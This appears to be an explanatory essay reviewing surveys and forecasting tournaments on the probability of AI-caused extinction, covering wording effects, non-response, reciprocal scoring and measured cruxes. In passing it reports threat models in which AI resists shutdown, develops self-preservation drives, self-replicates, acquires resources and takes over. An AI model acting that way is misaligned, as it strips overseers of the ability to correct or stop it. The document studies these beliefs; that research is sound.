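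The two answers differ by a factor of 750,000, although neither version of the question contained any evidence about extinction. A person would need about twelve independent reports, each tripling the odds of extinction, to move from the lower answer to the higher one through evidence.

The examples and the answer format both changed, so we can't tell which mattered more. Asking for a percentage encourages people to pick a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1 in 100. The lightning example offers a number 3,000 times smaller, and the "1 in X" format makes it easy to go lower still. The two versions therefore push answers in opposite directions, and it would be a mistake to treat 1 in 15 million as the public's real opinion, since most people probably had no number in mind until they were asked for one.

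### Whether researchers are as easy to sway

The AI Impacts surveys show that wording can shift researchers' forecasts too. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated the chance that machines would beat humans at every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for that chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The first group put a 50 percent chance at 34 years away, and the second put it at 17.

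Changing "tasks" to "occupations" had an even larger effect. Researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but not every occupation until 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. Perhaps full automation seemed harder to the second group because they had just thought about surgeons, truck drivers and other particular jobs.

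These effects are large, but far smaller than a factor of 750,000. Grace also argues that a researcher who answers "5 percent" is unlikely to mean one in a million, since someone who believed that would more naturally enter 0 or 1. The theory would also have to explain the many people who said 10 or 50 percent, since they can't all have meant something tiny. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI, and have presumably seen other examples of rare events, give numbers similar to other people's or somewhat higher.

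The first two arguments are good. The last is weaker, because people who considered the danger absurd would have had little reason to keep thinking about it. As of October 2025, Grace knew of only one experiment that had found the lightning effect. No one has tested it on AI researchers, so we don't know how they would answer after reading about lightning.

Earlier forecasts can also anchor new ones. Participants in the 2022 tournament received background material listing seven previous estimates of AI risk. Four were 5 percent, and the others were 10 percent, "0 to 10%" and 0.05 percent. The AI experts ended with a median of 3 percent for extinction by 2100, not far from the most common number on the list. But superforecasters had the same material and ended at 0.38 percent, so the list alone can't have determined anyone's answer.

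The list may have limited how high an estimate people felt comfortable giving. One participant, who gave 22 percent, suspected that others didn't want to sound crazier than the "doomer" position, which they took to be Toby Ord's 10 percent and a similar figure from Carlsmith. If so, the list could have lowered the high estimates without much effect on the low ones.

Published surveys can influence later surveys in the same way. The invitation to the 2023 round linked to a page about the 2022 results, which discussed extinction some way down, so a few respondents may have seen the earlier answer before giving their own. The 5 percent figure can't have started that way, because respondents in 2016 had no previous round to copy, but later answers of 5 percent may not all be independent opinions.

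### The people who did not reply

About 85 percent of the researchers invited to take part in the 2023 survey did not respond. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results exaggerate the worry in the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the survey with effective altruism, a movement that increasingly treats AI as a threat to human existence. Critics say the movement's interest in speculative dangers distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

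Grace tried to keep the subject from influencing who took part. The invitation described it only as "the future of AI progress". In 2022 she sent some invitations with the logos of organizations known for their work on AI risk and others with no logo, and 8 to 9 percent of people replied in either case, before reminders raised the rate. She was trying to get more replies rather than run a careful experiment, so this is only modest evidence. About 95 percent of those who answered anything in 2023 reached the end, so few people left when they came to the uncomfortable questions.

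Her best evidence is that respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment. These people are unlikely to have filled in a long questionnaire out of concern about AI risk. Only about one respondent in ten called the social impacts a particular interest, so AI safety researchers can't have been a large part of the sample.

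This does less to rule out the opposite problem, that researchers who find the subject silly didn't take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a way to say why. Only twelve did, and two of them said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks getting attention at the expense of other problems.

Suppose researchers who put the chance of something like extinction at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else. If they made up 45 percent of the sample, they would make up only 29 percent of the field. The true median could well be below 5 percent, but more than a quarter of AI researchers would still put the risk at 10 percent or more.

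### Asking only the people who work on the problem

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, his own institute and two university research centers. Forty-four replied. He first asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20 percent for the first question and 30 percent for the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent.

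These medians are several times higher than those from AI Impacts, but they cover a much broader outcome. The future could fall far short of what was possible without anyone dying or losing power. One respondent gave 50 percent on the second question and added that a narrower reading might lower the answer to 15. Another said "drastically less" was confusing, because it could describe either a wonderful future that might have been better still or a world that AI had destroyed.

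Specialists also disagreed widely. One respondent gave about 2 percent on both questions, and another gave 98 and 96. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at five leading organizations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim much like his first question. Only 11 of the 19 respondents who fitted his description gave an answer that high.

A more recent survey used wording closer to that of AI Impacts. Before a 2026 summit on existential risk, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent. So people who work on existential risk still give far higher estimates than AI researchers in general when asked about similar outcomes.

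They may have learned something that other researchers don't know. But people also choose their careers partly because of what they already believe, and someone who puts the risk at one in a million will rarely spend a working life on it. The AI Impacts data allow a rough calculation of how much this could matter. Suppose that a researcher's chance of going into safety work is proportional to their p(doom), so that someone at 50 percent is ten times as likely to go as someone at 5 percent. The answers to the plain extinction question in 2023 had a mean of 16.2 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 23. The average p(doom) of those who went into safety work would then be

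(16.2² + 23²) ÷ 16.2 = 49 percent.

The safety researchers' average in this example is three times the overall average, even though nobody has read a paper or changed their mind. A much weaker tendency of the same kind would be enough to produce the means of 30 to 40 percent in the two specialist surveys.

Estimates also differ between audiences. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people attending an event on the subject at Harvard answered a version of the plain extinction question before it started, and their mean estimate was 50.5 percent. The paper lists self-selection as one likely reason this was higher than in the AI Impacts survey, along with some differences in wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

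Safety researchers may still be right, and some may have entered the field because they saw a real danger before others did. Selection could also lower the average estimate among AI researchers in general, because those who think their work may kill everyone have a reason to leave. But we can't take the high numbers from safety researchers as evidence that studying the problem makes people more worried.

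### Knowing the arguments and being worried

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and most of the few safety researchers came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for six of the statements.

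| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
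| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think it would have no goals of its own, that someone could switch it off, and that the risks were overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

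These are clusters of beliefs rather than separate camps of people. Overall, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least 20 percent must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think that a danger deserves attention and that others exaggerate it.

The three groups differ surprisingly little on whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but far more on whether people could turn it off anyway. The superforecasters who answered Carlsmith's questions disagreed with him on a similar point.

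Field also measured how familiar respondents were with four AI safety concepts. One was instrumental convergence, the name for Carlsmith's point that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain power. Of the respondents, 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts, and Field thinks this gap in knowledge significantly influences how people judge the risk. If that is right, explaining the concepts should make more researchers worried.

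But researchers may well have been worried before they learned these concepts. People already alarmed about AI have a reason to read about instrumental convergence, while others can work in machine learning for decades without needing the term. Another of the four concepts, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Recognizing that term mostly shows that someone has read the writing of a community that was worried about AI from the start.

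The few safety researchers in the sample may also have produced much of the link between knowledge and concern. Every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, so there were probably seven of them. They know the vocabulary and strongly reject the claim that the risks are overstated. On a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), being a safety researcher has a correlation of about 0.4 with rejecting that claim. Field counts two beliefs as linked if their correlation is at least 0.25. These few people could therefore make knowledge and concern appear linked even if the two were unrelated among the other hundred respondents.

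The most concerned participants in Field's data were slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning concepts, so a skeptic could draw the opposite conclusion, that people worry because they don't understand how the systems work. Many researchers believe something like this. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 55 percent of those asked said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

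The AI Impacts sample is better for testing whether knowledge affects p(doom), because it is much larger and safety researchers are a small part of it. Respondents who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave only somewhat higher estimates than those who had thought little, and some of that difference must come from worried people choosing to think about the subject more. So learning the arguments probably raises ordinary AI researchers' p(doom) only a little, if at all, though a person can think about advanced AI for a long time without encountering the particular arguments Field had in mind.

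## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran a tournament partly to find out whether people would change their estimates after arguing with someone who disagrees. Surveys can't show this because they collect only one answer from each researcher. From June to October, 169 people estimated how likely AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers were to devastate humanity. They debated their answers online and could earn money for being accurate or persuasive, yet few of them changed their minds much.

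### Four stages

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, says that about 500 people applied to take part as experts and that research assistants checked their expertise. The final 80 included 32 AI specialists, and the rest worked on nuclear war, biology, climate or long-run risks in general.

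The organizers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used phrases like "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. In the tournament, extinction meant that the human population fell below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant that more than 10 percent of living people died within five years.

Participants first made their forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and could revise their forecasts. In the third stage, the organizers merged these into mixed teams. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their reasoning at every stage and wrote more than five million words in all.

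Every participant had to estimate the main risks by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much money the largest AI training run would cost. For questions with an answer by 2030, the institute set aside money for bonuses under a "proper" scoring rule, under which people can expect to earn most by stating what they really believe. Teammates also voted on who had given the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners got cash.

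### Paying people to predict one another

Paying forecasters a bonus for accuracy does not work when the outcome won't be known until 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the general problem is a combination of extreme stakes, slow feedback, and a lack of easily found early signs of the long-run outcome. For the later dates, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

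Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing accurate forecasters into two groups and having each person predict the other group's median. In the tournament, participants gave three numbers for each long-run question: their own estimate, a prediction of what the superforecasters would say, and a prediction of what the experts would say. For an invented superforecaster called Mia, it might go like this:

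1. Mia puts her own estimate of AI extinction by 2100 at 4 percent. No payment depends on this number.
2. She predicts that the other superforecasters' median will be 1 percent.
3. Five superforecasters whose answers she can't see say 0.01, 0.1, 0.4, 2 and 10 percent, so their median is 0.4 percent.
4. Her error is 0.6 percentage points. If the penalty is the square of the error, as in the 2021 proposal, it is 0.36.

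If Mia had assumed that the others agreed with her, and so had predicted 4 percent, her penalty would have been 12.96, or 36 times as large. She then does the same for the experts.

A prize for guessing other people's opinions can produce good forecasts if some participants are known to work carefully. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Any of these answers would win if all three people gave it, so they might well settle on the one that takes the least effort. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modeling, they can only match her by doing it too.

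The argument assumes that people who put effort into a forecast expect others who do the same to reach the same answer, which is a poor assumption for AI risk. A worried expert who wants the prize for predicting superforecasters' answers should give a low number, whatever the expert believes. Private knowledge causes a similar problem. Someone who has read an untranslated article would do best to ignore it if nobody else has seen it. The 2021 paper's remedy is large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about half a percent. Sharing works for articles, but less well for hunches that people can't put into words.

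The organizers avoided some of this trouble by asking for people's own estimates separately, and the institute's published medians mostly come from those answers. So the prize gave people no direct reason to shade their own estimates toward the consensus or to make them accurate.

In an earlier experiment, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, who answered short-run questions. A third were unpaid, a third were paid for being close to the truth, and a third were paid for being close to superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. This is decent evidence that paying people to predict superforecasters' answers makes them try as hard as paying them to predict events. It doesn't show whether superforecasters' opinions about 2100 are worth predicting.

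### The AI forecasts

Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the following medians from 88 superforecasters and 29 or 30 AI experts.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
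| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. For extinction by 2030, the ratio was 200, but the two estimates differed by only about 0.02 percentage points. A ratio between such small numbers doesn't mean much, given how far a change of wording moved the public's answers.

 

The superforecasters also expected the danger later than the experts did. They placed more than 90% of their estimated extinction risk after 2050, compared with a little under two thirds for the experts.

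Most of the disagreement is about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. For 2100, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction is 18 percent of their median probability of catastrophe, and for the experts the ratio is 25 percent. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide to what individuals think, but these suggest that the groups had fairly similar views on how likely a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone.

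Both groups put the probability of extinction from asteroids and other natural causes, for which there is a long record, at about 0.004 percent, so the experts did not simply inflate every small probability. The groups disagreed again on nuclear war, where the specialists' estimates were several times higher. The superforecasters put the probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4 percent, almost twice their estimate for one caused by AI, but they considered AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction.

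People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile the world is. It could also come from consistent reasoning about AI, since someone who expects AI to help people make weapons should raise all three estimates.

Despite these differences, the groups largely agreed on how to allocate additional resources. When asked to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the various risks, both gave AI the largest share. A forecaster could consider an AI catastrophe unlikely and still favor this allocation if they believed too few people were working on the risk.

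### What they argued about

Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median expert thought a system with a long list of advanced abilities would exist by 2046, and the median superforecaster said 2060. The groups differed much more about AI's effects. The experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent.

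The skeptics first questioned AI progress, arguing that making models larger might stop working and that people had been wrongly predicting advanced AI for decades. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some superforecasters still regarded the latest advances as more hype.

They also argued that, even if the technology arrived, killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down. It might look for resources in space instead. They said that humans would defend themselves, that AI would improve security as well as threaten it, and that governments would not hand critical systems to machines they considered risky.

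The worried side replied that an AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, attacks on supply chains or technologies nobody has invented yet, and would need to succeed only once. They argued that it could have a motive without malice. It might resist shutdown, as in Carlsmith's argument, or pursue its goal so hard that it used up what humans need to live. Several AIs might also kill people while fighting over resources. They thought the gain in efficiency would be too tempting for people to keep machines away from critical systems.

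The point about remote populations is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than catastrophe. But it does little to explain why the groups disagreed, because both had already rated extinction less likely than catastrophe by a similar proportion. The arguments about regulation and human defenses matter more because they concern whether a catastrophe happens at all.

Some discussions never got to these questions. Karger recalls that some experts said they had based their forecasts on Toby Ord's book, and superforecasters replied that the book was one random philosopher's opinion, not evidence. In other discussions, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had missed, and the teammate revised their forecast.

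### Assuming that advanced AI arrives

A survey after the tournament tested how much of the disagreement came from different expectations about progress. It asked participants to assume that by 2070 there would be artificial general intelligence, defined as either cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or something equally transformative.

| Median probability of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
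|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The top row differs from the main results because it covers only people who answered the survey. With the assumption, the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled and the experts' tripled. The experts' estimate for 2100 was still six times the superforecasters', so different expectations about when AGI arrives can explain only a small part of the gap. For 2200, it was only a little more than twice as high, which suggests that many superforecasters expected any disaster to take longer.

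The rise from 0.225 to 1 percent may not be the effect of AGI. The tournament had asked about extinction caused by AI, but Hadshar notes that the follow-up asked about human extinction without specifying a cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was already 1 percent, with no assumption about AGI. Some of them may have been estimating that broader risk in the follow-up.

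If they did mean AI alone, their estimates appear inconsistent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.225 percent overall, and at 1 percent if AGI arrives by 2070, can't consistently give AGI more than a 22.5 percent chance of arriving by then. Yet the median superforecaster expected advanced AI by 2060. The definitions of AGI and advanced AI differ, and medians need not be consistent with each other as one person's beliefs should be, but people also give answers like these when they judge each question separately.

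### How far the estimates moved

According to Karger, the superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2100 started at 0.5 percent and ended at 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' median started at 6 percent and ended at 3 percent. The gap between the medians roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the ratio between them shrank much less, from 12 to about 8.

Both groups became less worried, so the superforecasters moved away from the experts' initial median. If the groups had split their initial difference, both medians would have moved to 3.25 percent. The experts ended near that figure, but the superforecasters did not move toward it.

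Karger doesn't want to put much weight on even this amount of convergence. The change is statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which is doubtful because the forecasters spent months in teams. Persuasion may have lowered the experts' estimates, but so may the news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time.

About half the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out of the tournament, which makes it harder to measure how much the forecasts moved. The final medians include 88 of the 89 superforecasters, so they must contain the last answers of people who had left. Because those answers could no longer change, the medians may understate how much the group would have moved if everyone had stayed. Karger suspects that the people who left wouldn't have changed their minds much anyway.

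*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) sums up the result as "minimal convergence of beliefs". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that few minds changed even among the most active participants. One expert, however, thought he had persuaded quite a few people to raise their estimates, partly by clearing up misreadings of the questions. He may well have done so, but other people must have lowered theirs.

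### The people who predicted others best

Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, the median estimate for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Among the best fifth of AI experts, it was 0.24 percent, less than a tenth of the median for all AI experts, though that group had only five people.

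If people who are good at predicting opinions are also good at predicting events, this is a reason to trust the lower numbers. Hadshar reports some evidence of such a link for short-range questions but says it is unclear whether the link holds for forecasts decades ahead.

The superforecasters' high scores also have a less flattering explanation. They were no better than the experts at predicting what experts would say, and their advantage came from predicting one another. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they know one another's habits better than an expert meeting them for the first time would.

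The pattern within each group could also arise without any difference in skill. Most of us assume that other people think somewhat as we do. If the true median forecast is 0.38 percent, a person who believes 0.1 percent and assumes others agree will miss by 0.28 percentage points, while a person who believes 20 percent and assumes the same will miss by nearly 20. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Misjudging opponents' views is a failing in a debate, but these participants could still have been right about AI.

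### Why so few people changed their minds

Ideal reasoners who share their evidence and consider one another's conclusions should end up closer together than the participants did. Karger and colleagues suggest that the participants were ordinary reasoners who looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed. Forecasters who could soon be embarrassed by a mistake, as with next year's election, have a good reason to listen to the other side. That reason is missing when they forecast events in 2100. In support of this explanation, Karger and colleagues report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, when they could soon be proved wrong.

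This explanation fits, but so does honest disagreement. As Karger himself says in the Rodriguez and Harris interview, two people can expect nearly the same progress over the next two years, one because she sees the start of an exponential curve and the other because he sees a burst that will fade. Their long-run forecasts would be far apart even if neither was protecting a favorite belief. The superforecasters also lacked feedback on their long-run estimates, so they had just as little to fear from an estimate that was too low.

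Critics have pointed to how the organizers recruited experts. They advertised on blogs, Twitter and the Effective Altruism Forum, where a notice called *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* invited people to answer questions about their views on existential risk. About 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Karger calls the experts a convenience sample and says they were probably younger than most people picture.

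Selection affected the superforecasters as well. Three told Karger that they didn't want to take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the most dismissive may be missing. The most alarmed experts may have been too busy working on the problem to spend months forecasting it. Recruitment can explain much of the initial gap, but it explains the lack of movement only if the people it attracted were unusually hard to persuade, which is plausible for someone who has built a career around the danger.

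The superforecasters may also have seen little reason to defer to the experts because they didn't recognize their expertise. One superforecaster wrote afterwards that he had met no one with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that he seemed to know as much about AI risk as the experts he talked to. However, he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, and the experts did include published AI researchers.

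Several participants blamed the format. In comments under the institute's announcement, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast, then waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time he had forgotten the details. His dozen teammates were mostly anonymous, and their notes often looked hasty. Another had never had a conversation in a comment thread that changed anyone's beliefs, and kept wanting to set up calls. By the time superforecasters and experts met, people had been working for months and were tired, and some had grown loyal to their original teams. Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, thought some were excellent, while others felt like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand".

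Participants' limited engagement must have contributed to the small changes in estimates, but it can't fully explain them, because the most active participants hardly changed their estimates either. Karger also objects that the same criticism, that people should have spent longer on it, could be made of any study.

The tournament's payments probably didn't help change people's estimates. They rewarded participants for persuading others and for predicting others' estimates, but not for improving their own estimates on the long-run questions. A participant who understood the opposing side perfectly could win the prize for predicting its estimates without changing their own p(doom).

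Karger says he would now ask fewer questions and guide the arguments more closely. In the tournament, no one had the job of noticing when two people were stuck and helping them find exactly where they disagreed.

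## The 2023 study that brought concerned experts and skeptics together

The Forecasting Research Institute gave moderators that job in a smaller follow-up study in April and May 2023. It paid 22 people with very different views of AI to spend eight weeks working out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the method an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

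The 11 skeptics came from the 2022 tournament. All had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent, and their reasoning had impressed the organizers or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The organizers found the 11 concerned participants through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and then through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. They expected all 11 to put the risk above 10 percent, but three put it at 10 percent or lower.

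Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, usually joined by a moderator. On the calls they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their estimates. The skeptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned experts from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

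### Who moved, and why

The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The odds fell by a quarter in the first group and rose by a fifth in the second. Each median moved only because one participant changed their estimate. If the participant who went from 25 to 20 percent had stayed at 25, the concerned group's median would still have been 25.

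Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them.

| Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | More weight on futures in which AI takes over but people survive |
| 60% | 30% | Growing public awareness of the risk |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | The extinction of other human species seemed a less grim precedent than before |
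| 21% | 18% | The original estimate had left out regulation |
| 4% | 2.4% | None |

Rosenberg and colleagues attribute three of these changes, those from 60, 25 and 21 percent, to the attention that policymakers and the public gave AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Together they account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the six people lowered their estimates. The skeptics' arguments contributed little to these three changes, though discussion may have reminded the person who started at 21 percent about regulation. The participant who went from 65 to 55 percent did credit the discussions, but most of that drop came from moving probability to a kind of AI takeover that the study didn't count as an existential catastrophe.

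Five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them. One more changed a number only because the first had been mistyped. One skeptic went from 0.4 to 1.1 percent after thinking about a period when AI would be gaining control over people without yet being clearly superior to them. Another had given 0.000001 percent, then noticed that events in the next seven years might well change this number, almost certainly upward, and so multiplied it by ten. Arguments clearly influenced some skeptics but had very little effect on how far apart the groups were.

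### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. Critics of the tournament had favored the simplest one, that people hadn't engaged with the other side's arguments or hadn't understood them. This study gave participants far more opportunity to do both. At the end, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists largely matched. The concerned participants knew, for example, that skeptics thought it would be very hard to kill everyone and that they distrusted theories without real-life examples.

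The skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case left out an important argument from that group's own list, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. Soares had made a similar argument against Carlsmith. A reader pointed out the omission under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the results. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them, and three of the concerned group said they were dissatisfied with the skeptics.

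Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against this explanation "moderate" in the summary and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, because the organizers had picked the skeptics for their low estimates, and a tournament full of arguments about AI had already failed to persuade them. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics replied to this criticism that many hours of debate could still have exposed flaws in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. That is fair, but it is better evidence about these 11 people than about how a typical superforecaster would respond.

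### How to measure a crux

The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. If so, their estimates should converge once they knew what had happened. The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. For 37 of them, nearly all with a deadline of 2030, participants gave the chance of a yes and the p(doom) they would have after a yes. The organizers then calculated what each person's p(doom) would have to be after a no.

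They then measured how much a person could expect to learn from the answer, which they call its "value of information". The measure uses entropy, a standard way of putting a number on uncertainty. For a probability *p*, entropy in bits is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

It is 1 at a probability of 50 percent and falls to zero as the probability approaches 0 or 100 percent. In an example that Rosenberg and colleagues give, someone with a p(doom) of 25 percent finds a crux with a 20 percent chance of a yes:

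| Answer to the crux | Chance of this answer | p(doom) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not known yet | – | 25% | 0.811 |
| Yes | 20% | 6.2% | 0.335 |
| No | 80% | 29.7% | 0.878 |

The two possible estimates have to average back to 25 percent, since otherwise the person should already have changed it:

0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25.0 percent

The average entropy, however, goes down:

0.20 × 0.335 + 0.80 × 0.878 = 0.769

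The person can therefore expect to lose 0.042 of the original 0.811 bits of uncertainty, or about 5 percent. If the answer is no, which is more likely, the person ends up slightly more uncertain than before. Learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all 0.811 bits.

The example is about as informative as the median concerned participant's best crux. The median skeptic's best crux would remove about 10 percent of the uncertainty, though someone who puts the probability of doom at 0.1 percent has very little uncertainty to begin with.

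An event that would greatly change someone's estimate can still be a poor crux if it is unlikely. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 2 percent if experts agreed by 2030 on a solution in principle to the problem of aligning AI, but gave such agreement only a 5 percent chance. Other events were likely enough but seemed irrelevant. Learning whether the US economy would grow unusually fast, or whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release, had no value for the median person in either group.

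Even a major advance in AI could barely change people's estimates. In 2023, participants estimated the chance that AI would solve one of a set of famous open mathematical problems by 2030. The median skeptic said 20 percent and the median concerned participant 10 percent. The median concerned participant expected to put the probability of doom at 20 percent if this happened and 24 percent if it didn't, while the median skeptic expected to put it at 0.12 percent if it happened and 0.10 percent if it didn't. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI, Claude, to prove one of the problems, the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks proofs by computer, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

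The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about whether researchers could align AI, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Research that settled one group's main doubts might therefore do little to settle the other's.

People may not be good at predicting what will change their minds, which is a problem for all of these measurements. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates within weeks because of policy and public attention. Another question asked whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. In forecasts made in about ten minutes, the median concerned participant's p(doom) if that happened was 37 percent. When the organizers asked for about an hour's thought on nearly the same question, the median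 was 17 percent, which meant that the disasters would now lower p(doom) rather than raise it.

### The best shared crux

To find out which questions would bring the two sides together, Rosenberg and colleagues paired every skeptic with every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. For each pair, they compared the current disagreement with the disagreement expected once the answer was known. The best crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves without human help, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off "in the wild".

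The median pair on this question were a skeptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| p(doom) now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| p(doom) after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| p(doom) after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake and Yael also disagree about how likely a yes is, so the calculation uses 22 percent, the geometric mean of their odds. The expected gap is then about 21.7 points, 1 point smaller than it is now. The crux was the best question that 22 people could find in eight weeks, and it closes 5.35 percent of the disagreement on the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues prefer.

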